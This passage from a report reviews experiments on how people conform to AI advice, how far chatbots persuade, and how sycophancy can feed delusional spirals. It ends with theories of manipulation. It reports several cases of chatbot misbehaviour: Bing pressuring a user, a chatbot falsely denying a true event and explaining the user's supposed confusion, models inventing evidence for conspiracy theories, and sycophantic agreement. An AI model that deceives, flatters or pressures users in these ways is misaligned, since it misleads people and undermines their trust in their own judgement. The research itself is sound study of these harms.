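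Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five confederates in each group. The confederates answered wrongly on six of ten comparisons, and participants went along with them 33% of the time. Almost nobody made a mistake when the confederates were right, so the lines were not too hard to judge. A second group, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, still went along with the wrong answers 25% of the time.

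Psychologists distinguish two reasons people conform, or change their answers to match those of others. Under informational influence, a person thinks the others may know better, while under normative influence, a person wants to fit in or avoid disapproval. Asch's count of wrong answers includes both participants who had begun to doubt their eyes because they thought the others saw better and participants who named the wrong line to avoid standing out, who may still have trusted their eyes completely.

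Franzen and Mader also gave their participants a self-esteem questionnaire after the line task. The scores had no clear relation to how often people had yielded to the group, but general self-esteem is not the same as trust in one's eyesight.

A chatbot user is usually alone, with no group to embarrass them, so informational influence should matter more. But a chatbot can still apply social pressure. For example, Bing told a user to admit to being wrong about the year and apologise, a demand that offered no evidence about the date.

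### Following machines and following people

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, asked 354 adults in South Korea to make eight judgements about pictures. Some were about quantities, such as the number of blue shapes, and others required interpretation, such as how cautious a person seemed. After each judgement, participants saw four similar opinions and could change their answer. One group saw the opinions under the names of well-known AI services, and the other saw them under ordinary Korean names.

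The researchers measured conformity by how far people moved towards the average opinion, *M*:

conformity = (|first answer − *M*| − |second answer − *M*|) ÷ (|first answer − *M*| + |second answer − *M*|)

Someone who starts 4 points away from *M* and ends 1 point away scores 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, and someone who doesn't move scores 0. People conformed only slightly more to the AI services than to other people, by about 0.05. They conformed less on matters of interpretation than on quantities, whichever source they saw.

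People who reported more social exclusion in their lives conformed less to the AI services but conformed to humans as much as others did. Lee and colleagues suggest that people treat AI more as a source of information than as company. The result does not support the idea that chatbots sway isolated people most easily. However, the participants saw a few fixed opinions, which is very different from months of conversation with a companion chatbot.

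In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of influence. Sixty people played an assistant physician choosing between two illnesses. In each case they learned one symptom and saw up to three diagnoses, some from human clinicians and some from AI. The researchers told participants that the symptom and every diagnosis each had a 66.7% chance of pointing to the right illness, so all deserved equal weight.

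The researchers used participants' stated confidence to estimate how much weight they gave each source, with 1 as the correct weight. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, a human diagnosis 1.00 and an AI diagnosis 0.87. If the symptom suggests one illness and a single AI clinician names the other, the two should cancel out and leave the participant at 50%. With these weights, the average participant would instead be about 59% sure of the illness the symptom suggested.

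Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight participants gave to human advice as normative influence, because the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate. But participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the instructions claimed, in which case the influence would be informational. In a second experiment, with 50 people and advisers of varying accuracy, participants gave human and AI advice the same weight (0.30) and again gave more weight to their own information (0.72).

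People followed advice from AI slightly more than advice from humans in the Korean study, and slightly less or equally in the medical one, possibly because the medical participants knew how accurate each adviser was supposed to be. The Korean participants had to guess, and may have relied on AI services' reputation for being good with numbers.

Advice from several AIs can affect people much as the unanimous group affected Asch's participants. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people in Japan read short profiles and predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

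The most relevant cases are those where the participant was right at first and most of the AIs were wrong. In the income prediction task, participants kept their correct answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI disagreed with the other two. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

Agreement among advisers is evidence, though. When three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right about 93% of the time. The AIs in this experiment had learned from the same data, so they tended to make the same mistakes and their agreement was weaker evidence. Chatbots with similar training cutoffs could all deny a true news report, which limits the value of asking a second chatbot.

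Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but average ratings of the pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba tested for a link between felt pressure and switching in nine groups and found a significant link in only one, which could easily be chance. Most of the influence therefore seems to have been informational.

People sometimes reject a confident AI's judgement. In a study of lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants' ratings differed from those of a fairly accurate AI by an average of 26 points when the AI was very confident that someone was lying, and by 15 points when it was very confident that someone was telling the truth. People may be more willing to accept an AI's judgement that someone is truthful than its judgement that someone is lying.

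### More confident and less accurate

Participants in these studies had to choose an answer, but in real life people can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether a chatbot makes them less likely to do so. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot almost always got wrong, so its advice was rarely worth following.

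In one experiment, 812 people answered questions with or without access to a chatbot's advice. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI available, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI available, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
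| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without payment, people who could consult the chatbot were right about a third as often as those who could not, and two and a half times as confident. People who declined to answer may account for a small part of the gap in confidence, since they presumably gave low ratings. But even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers without AI would average only about 36, so access to the chatbot would still have added about 40 points.

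Payment partly reversed the effect. People asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they hardly ever declined to answer. In two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question. People with AI advice then declined more questions, up from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. Without AI, paid participants declined about 40%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results were similar.

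Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people abandoned correct answers. The groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have answered correctly. However, nobody recorded an answer before seeing the advice. Some people may have remembered the uniform correctly but accepted the chatbot's wrong answer, while others may never have tried to remember it and so had no correct answer to abandon.

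In the first experiment in Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 359 people attempted seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive one to the others. Participants could have checked its advice by working out the answer themselves.

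Shaw and Nave found that people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles they were given. People with access to one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept a machine's answer without examining it.

Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Some of this increase was justified. If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51% overall, about 5 points more than those without it. Their confidence rose by nearly 12 points, so they became more overconfident, but by far less than in the film experiment. They rated their confidence only once for all seven puzzles, so the experiment cannot show how sure they were of the answers the chatbot got wrong.

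The chatbot's wording probably contributes to this confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, both in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions, each with the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

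When a reply opened with strong certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these figures by the share of such replies that were wrong in a separate test of GPT-4o. They estimated that a person would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer about 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. Models hedged more often in Japanese, but people took hedges less seriously than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it might seem.

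Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. "The mayor has not resigned" may therefore be at least as persuasive as "I'm certain the mayor has not resigned". But their participants had no answer of their own to defend, so the experiment tests trust in a chatbot's confidence but not whether that confidence can overcome a user's knowledge.

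### Yielding without self-doubt

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, recorded people's answers and confidence before and after an AI contradicted them. Eighty-one people read descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI voice recommend a diagnosis and answered again. The researchers set the recommendation to agree with each person's choice half the time.

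When the AI disagreed, people changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.42 to 4.34, because it rose in one group and fell in the other. People who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in their own, while people who kept their original diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident.

How often people change their answers is a poor measure of self-doubt. Someone who adopts a machine's answer may feel surer than before because they see the machine as an authority, while someone who keeps their own answer may become less sure of it. The second case is closer to a gaslighting-like effect, although some of that person's doubt is probably reasonable. A study that counted only changed answers would record them as unaffected.

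The confidence ratings of people who switched to the AI's diagnosis are also hard to interpret. Someone who answers "6 out of 7" may trust the AI but think poorly of their own judgement. The film experiment has the same problem, because people rated their confidence in an answer that often came from the chatbot. To distinguish trust in the AI from confidence in one's own judgement, researchers would have to ask participants how well they think they would do alone.

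Judgement can also change without the person noticing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but an initial group of 50 people called 53% of them sad, a slight bias. The researchers trained a program on their answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

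Other participants then judged faces, saw the program's answer and could change their own. They did so in 32.7% of the cases where the program disagreed, compared with 11.3% when the second opinion came from another person. People changed their answers much more often when the source was labelled as an AI. Those who believed that the program was a human changed their answer in 16.8% of disagreements, and those who believed that a human was an AI did so in 31.8%.

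Participants' own first answers shifted as the experiment went on. They called 49.9% of sets sad before working with the program and 61.4% sad during the last block of trials with it, even though they gave each of these answers before seeing the program's answer. People paired with a human showed no such shift.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect when people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. A program that consistently overestimated made their estimates drift upwards. Participants thought that an accurate program had influenced them more than this biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. Their judgement got worse, and they had no apparent reason to doubt it. Like the people with false memories in "Experiments on memory", they had too much trust in themselves, which is different from losing self-trust.

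The studies measure different things:

| Study | What counts as yielding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Franzen and Mader | Repeating the group's wrong answer | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | Moving towards the opinions shown | Not measured |
| Zhong and colleagues | Weight given to advice | In each diagnosis |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Switching to the AI majority's answer | Before and after advice |
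| Marcoccia and colleagues | No longer declining to answer | In each answer, in one experiment |
| Shaw and Nave | Following the chatbot's answer | Once, for all the puzzles, in the first experiment |
| Rathi and colleagues | Choosing to rely on a reply | Not measured |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Changing a diagnosis | Before and after advice |
| Glickman and Sharot | Changing an answer, and drift in first answers | In the dot task |

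None of these studies reports testing participants' trust in their own judgement weeks or months later. People who lost confidence in a diagnosis may have forgotten about it by the evening, but repeated contradiction might do lasting harm that a single experiment cannot detect. Confidence generally rose after advice in Tsuchiya and Baba's study, so there is little reason to assume that AI advice lowers it in the short term.

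### Deferring to a better adviser

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible or even optimal, and their figures support this. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people used the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, access would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

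Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate program improved people's own estimates of the moving dots. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again on estimates they gave before seeing the program's answer. The process that spreads a program's bias can therefore also improve people's judgement. The film experiment, by contrast, used questions that the chatbot was almost certain to get wrong, so it shows how people respond to bad advice but not how often chatbots give it.

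The reply holds when the adviser has a good record on the kind of question being asked and the person has a poor one. People in the puzzle experiment were right less than half of the time on their own, so they had a lot to gain from advice. Someone recalling what they said at breakfast is usually much more likely to be right, and the chatbot had no direct access to what was said.

Suppose 190 of a person's 200 recent memories are correct, and a chatbot with no information about the events contradicts 20 of the 200 at random. About 19 of those 20 will be correct. If the person gives way as often as people did in the diagnosis experiment, they will abandon about nine memories, nearly all of them correct. The chatbot's accuracy on other subjects makes no difference, as in the earlier calculation of warranted doubt.

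Researchers can score a diagnosis or a puzzle against a correct answer, but they have no such answer for whether a remark hurt someone. Most of the evidence comes from what the person says and does, so it is hard to see how a chatbot could be shown to know users' feelings better than they do. It may still be useful for a chatbot to point out something the user can check and interpret, rather than just tell them what they feel. For example, if a user says they are not worried about a job interview, the chatbot could mention that they have brought it up in six conversations that week.

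People may resist more firmly when the subject is their own life. Participants in the medical experiment gave extra weight to the symptom they had learned about themselves, and those in the Korean study conformed less on matters of interpretation. But the symptom was a line in an imaginary patient's record, and the interpretations were of strangers and artworks. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that people assessing their own symptoms might trust their bodies over a general recommendation, or cling to a diagnosis they hope for or fear. Liu and his wife had taken part in the conversation with their son's teacher but still came to doubt it after reading ChatGPT's criticism of an email.

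## Experiments on how far a chatbot can change beliefs

In persuasion experiments, the chatbot argues for a position, whereas in most of the experiments on advice, a program gave an answer that participants could accept or reject. Participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that researchers have told to change their minds, and rate the claim again. Researchers usually compare them with a control group that talks about something else or has no conversation. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the chatbot's side than the control group did.

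### Political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people's views by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o changed views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change from talking with GPT-4o remained.

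The researchers also varied how the models argued, for example by telling stories or appealing to people's values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

Many of those claims were false, and the more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. About 81% of all claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% when they gave it another strategy. In the most persuasive conditions, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

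False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the chatbots are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Another worry is that a chatbot could tailor its arguments to what it knows about a person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If the chance of this were 50% in human debates, it would be about 65% with GPT-4. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 had no personal information,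 the odds were 21.3% higher than in human debates, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In a far larger study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Their models had at most the person's opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. The result may not hold for a companion chatbot that can draw on months of someone's conversations.

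A group led by the same researcher then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. Many later returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

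| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

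Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

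A chatbot can also use social pressure. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with a chatbot. In most cases, a second chatbot joined the discussion, posing as a fellow participant much like Asch's confederates, and began by raising objections. Participants' own attitudes changed more when the second chatbot came to agree, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand, and less when it did not.

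### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Conspiracy theories offer a clearer test than policies of whether a chatbot has improved someone's view, because most conspiracy theories are false, while policies are partly matters of opinion. Conspiracy theories also have a reputation for resisting evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in another. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation.

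In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 first reported, but belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months.

This is the best evidence that a chatbot can do good by contradicting people. The chatbot gave participants mostly accurate reasons to change their minds. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

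Two years later, some of the same researchers asked whether the method would work just as well in reverse. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it |
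|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary, told to use accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

The drops of 11 to 13 points broadly repeat the 2024 result. The figures compare people's ratings before and after the conversation, because these experiments had no control group. Earlier experiments found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

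With the ordinary model, the two effects were about the same size. A user who finds such a chatbot convincing has therefore learned very little about whether it is right. Suppose it persuades 30% of people when its side is true and 28% when its side is false. For someone who began at even odds, being persuaded should raise the chance that the claim is true only from 50% to about 52%. (These percentages are invented, but the effects in the table are similarly close.)

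Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it was still somewhat persuasive because it could select true facts that seemed to support the theory and omit their context, which checking each sentence would not have revealed.

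In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The way a developer trains a model can evidently determine whether it persuades people towards the truth or away from it.

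Even without such training, the chatbot was better on some measures at debunking theories than at promoting them. In the first experiment, 16% of the people it argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Debunking also had a much larger effect than promotion on what people were willing to post on social media.

False persuasion was easy to reverse, at least straight away. After the misleading conversation in the first experiment, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief dropped 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%. Such swings may mean that when people are unsure, their ratings partly reflect the last argument they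 heard. Outside an experiment, a correction isn't guaranteed, and a user might hold the false belief for months before encountering one.

Giving reasons seems to matter for deception as well. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared AI verdicts given with and without explanations. Across 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations, false verdicts were more persuasive with a deceptive explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it also explained how the user had supposedly become confused. On this evidence, such an explanation could make a false denial more convincing.

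A general warning may offer some protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read one before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and the title indicates that it helped. As with eyewitnesses, though, a warning like this could also make people reject true claims.

### Persuasion by agreement

A chatbot can also change a person's view by agreeing with it, because agreement may make the person more certain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in people's conflicts with others, the setting closest to the subject of this report. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.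 The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the agreeable chatbot then rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to apologise or make amends than those with the disapproving one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

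Cheng and colleagues interpret this as harm from sycophancy. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could arise because agreement made people surer, because disapproval made them less sure, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

The missing comparison matters because the disapproving chatbot told people they had behaved badly in an event for which it had only their description. If disapproval caused much of the gap, the result is some of the best experimental evidence that a chatbot can make people doubt their judgement of their own lives. Some of that doubt may have been justified. Nobody outside the conversation had judged who was right in the live experiment, whereas participants in two related experiments imagined situations where outside readers had already judged the person at fault. According to the 2025 preprint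 of the study, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, which left room for people's views to change.

A group that doesn't talk to a chatbot could help separate the two explanations. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses this design for a different kind of task. Some participants go straight to their final decision, while others first talk with an ordinary chatbot or with one instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they are leaning toward.

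The ratings also measure how people judged their conduct, not what they remembered of it. Someone who shouted at a sister might remember the shouting perfectly and change their mind only about whether she deserved it. The experiment therefore tests something like reinterpretation and does not show whether a chatbot's agreement or disapproval alters memory.

### A model of delusional spiralling

One conversation moved these ratings by about a point, but a delusional spiral builds up over many exchanges. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to ask whether this could happen to a perfectly logical user. The user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe. Each round has four steps:

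1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks privately at two facts about vaccines, each of which is either alarming or reassuring.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
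4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact has a 60% chance of being alarming if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. Suppose the user starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and says that she is worried about vaccines. A sycophantic chatbot reports something alarming, and she calculates:

new odds = 1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 1.5

Her belief that vaccines are dangerous is now 60%. In the next round, she is more likely to voice the same worry, and another alarming report would raise her belief to 69%. If she says instead that vaccines are safe, the chatbot supports that and her belief returns to 50%. Once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1 and she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

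Her reasoning is correct except for her assumption that the chatbot is impartial. When she is 90% sure that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her alarming facts only 40% of the time, because vaccines are safe, while a fully sycophantic one would do so 90% of the time. She treats her own opinion, repeated by the chatbot, as new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the false belief with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

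The researchers then forbade the chatbot to invent anything, which reduced spiralling but did not end it. The model's own numbers help to explain why. If vaccines are safe, the chance that at least one of the two facts is alarming is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. So when the user voices her worry, a fully sycophantic chatbot can truthfully support it in 64% of rounds. When she says vaccines are safe, it must report something alarming only if both facts are, which happens 16% of the time. If *p* is her belief that vaccines are dangerous:

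chance of an alarming report = 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half when *p* is above about 71%. Below that point her belief tends to recover, and above it the chatbot's true but selected facts tend to make her belief worse. A run of alarming news early on could push her above that point.

Chandra and colleagues also told the simulated user how sycophantic chatbots work, but not how often this one was sycophantic. She then spiralled much less often. She was fairly safe from very sycophantic chatbots, because she soon noticed that they always agreed with her. Moderate sycophancy could still mislead her, and a chatbot that used only true facts was harder to detect than one that invented them. Real users may do worse. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them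 but continued to spiral.

The model shows that a person can spiral without being stupid or mentally ill, but not how often real people spiral or why a particular person did. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers for it and did not fit them to anyone's behaviour. The simulated user has no emotions and no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, though Brooks escaped by consulting a second chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a later model that adds users' existing biases and their liking for flattery. In that model, a person's opinion can settle into either a delusional or an accurate view and sometimes switch between them.

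The model by Chandra and colleagues leaves out self-doubt, its most important omission for the study of gaslighting-like effects. The user never doubts her ability to reason, and the chatbot never sets out to contradict her. Someone who counted each repeated denial of a memory as new evidence, like the employee in the holiday example, would lose confidence in that memory by the same arithmetic. But a chatbot that kept denying the memory would have to resist the user's corrections, which is the opposite of the behaviour in the model.

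### From public facts to private experience

Nearly all these experiments, apart from those on personal conflicts, concern policies or public facts, about which a model may well have more information than the user. A chatbot could be much less persuasive about private experience. In the political experiments, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, and a chatbot could make few such claims when disputing a user's memory of what their brother said at breakfast. It could still cite general facts about memory, such as that people often misremember conversations and that stress can distort recall. Those facts are true but are almost no evidence of whether this particular memory is wrong. GPT-4o misled people about conspiracy theories in a similar way when instructed to be accurate.

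People may also hold their memories more firmly than participants held the beliefs in these studies. The 2026 conspiracy experiments recruited people who were unsure. In the 2024 experiments, people who rated their theory as extremely important to them changed their belief by only about 6 points. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. A frequent user who also trusts the chatbot a great deal could therefore be easier or harder to persuade.

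None of these experiments reports whether losing an argument made people trust their own judgement less. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may conclude only that they were wrong about that theory. In the 2024 study, belief in 15 conspiracy theories the chatbot had not discussed also fell by about 3 points, a faint hint of a broader effect. Participants may have become better at spotting bad evidence or less sure of their opinions in general, and the ratings fit both explanations.

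Most participants also had only one conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset closer to regular use, in which people discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation, so the chatbot was still not disputing anything that participants had seen or heard.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her partner is secretly tracking her. Talking her out of the idea might spare her months of fear and save the relationship if she is wrong, but it would leave her in danger and doubting what she had noticed if she is right. The chatbot can't tell whether she is right, and the experiments suggest that she couldn't tell from being persuaded either. It could instead show her how to check which people and apps can see her phone's location. That check might not settle the question, but it would give her evidence that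 doesn't depend on how well the chatbot argues.

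## When persuasion by a machine wrongs a person, and what the rules require

A doctor who persuades a reluctant patient to take a medicine by explaining what it does treats her well. If he persuades her with an invented statistic, he wrongs her, even if the medicine works. Philosophers usually call wrongful influence "manipulation", but they disagree about what makes it wrongful. The rules that lawmakers and AI companies have written for chatbots reflect the same disagreement.

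Three examples help to test the theories:

- A human resources chatbot that cannot see last month's messages tells an employee, "I never approved that holiday." In fact it did.
- A user calmly asks why she can't find a partner. The chatbot tells her that she is distressed and should take a breath, much as GPT-5.2 Instant tended to do.
- A man writes that traffic lights are changing to send him messages. The chatbot answers that the lights follow timers and road sensors, and suggests that he talk to his doctor.

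### Three theories of manipulation

Manipulation can work by giving people reasons, as when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories using true but carefully selected facts. This is a problem for the long-standing theory that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The theory fits shops that put sweets beside the till because tired customers buy them without thinking. But a soothing voice also works without reasons, and it usually wrongs nobody.

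Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't and couldn't easily notice. This explains why people feel played when they discover the manipulation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people sometimes manipulate others openly. When a father sighs "after all I've done for you", his daughter may see exactly what he is doing and still give in.

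Klenk's own theory is that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence shows the other person good reasons. An honest persuader picks a method because it reveals such reasons, while a manipulator picks it for something else, such as its effectiveness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk applies this to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they aren't trying to reveal reasons either. He used to call this attitude "carelessness", but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

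On this theory, manipulation requires no intention to deceive or harm. It does have limits, since *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* sets aside influence that is merely accidental. The theories give different verdicts on the three examples:

| Example | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Is it indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial of the holiday | No, if stated once | Partly | Depends on how the developer trained the model |
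| Calm user told she is distressed | Possibly | Partly | Probably |
| Delusion disputed with evidence | No | No | No, if the evidence prompted the reply |

The employee can consider the denial and reject it, so it does not bypass her reason, though it does give her a false premise to reason from. That judgement could change if the chatbot also pressured her, as Bing did when it told a user to apologise for being right about the year. Although the denial is in plain view, the employee cannot see that the chatbot has no access to the earlier conversation. Nobody, however, is using this hidden fact to exploit a weakness in her.

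Under Klenk's theory, the verdict depends on how the chatbot came to answer so firmly. Suppose testers rated "I never approved that" higher than "I have no record of that" because it sounded more competent, and the developer trained the model on those ratings without asking which reply was better supported. The developer would then have chosen a style of answer because people like it, without regard for whether they have good reason to believe it. If the developer had instead trained the model to admit when it has no record, and it still gave one such denial, that denial would be much closer to an accident.

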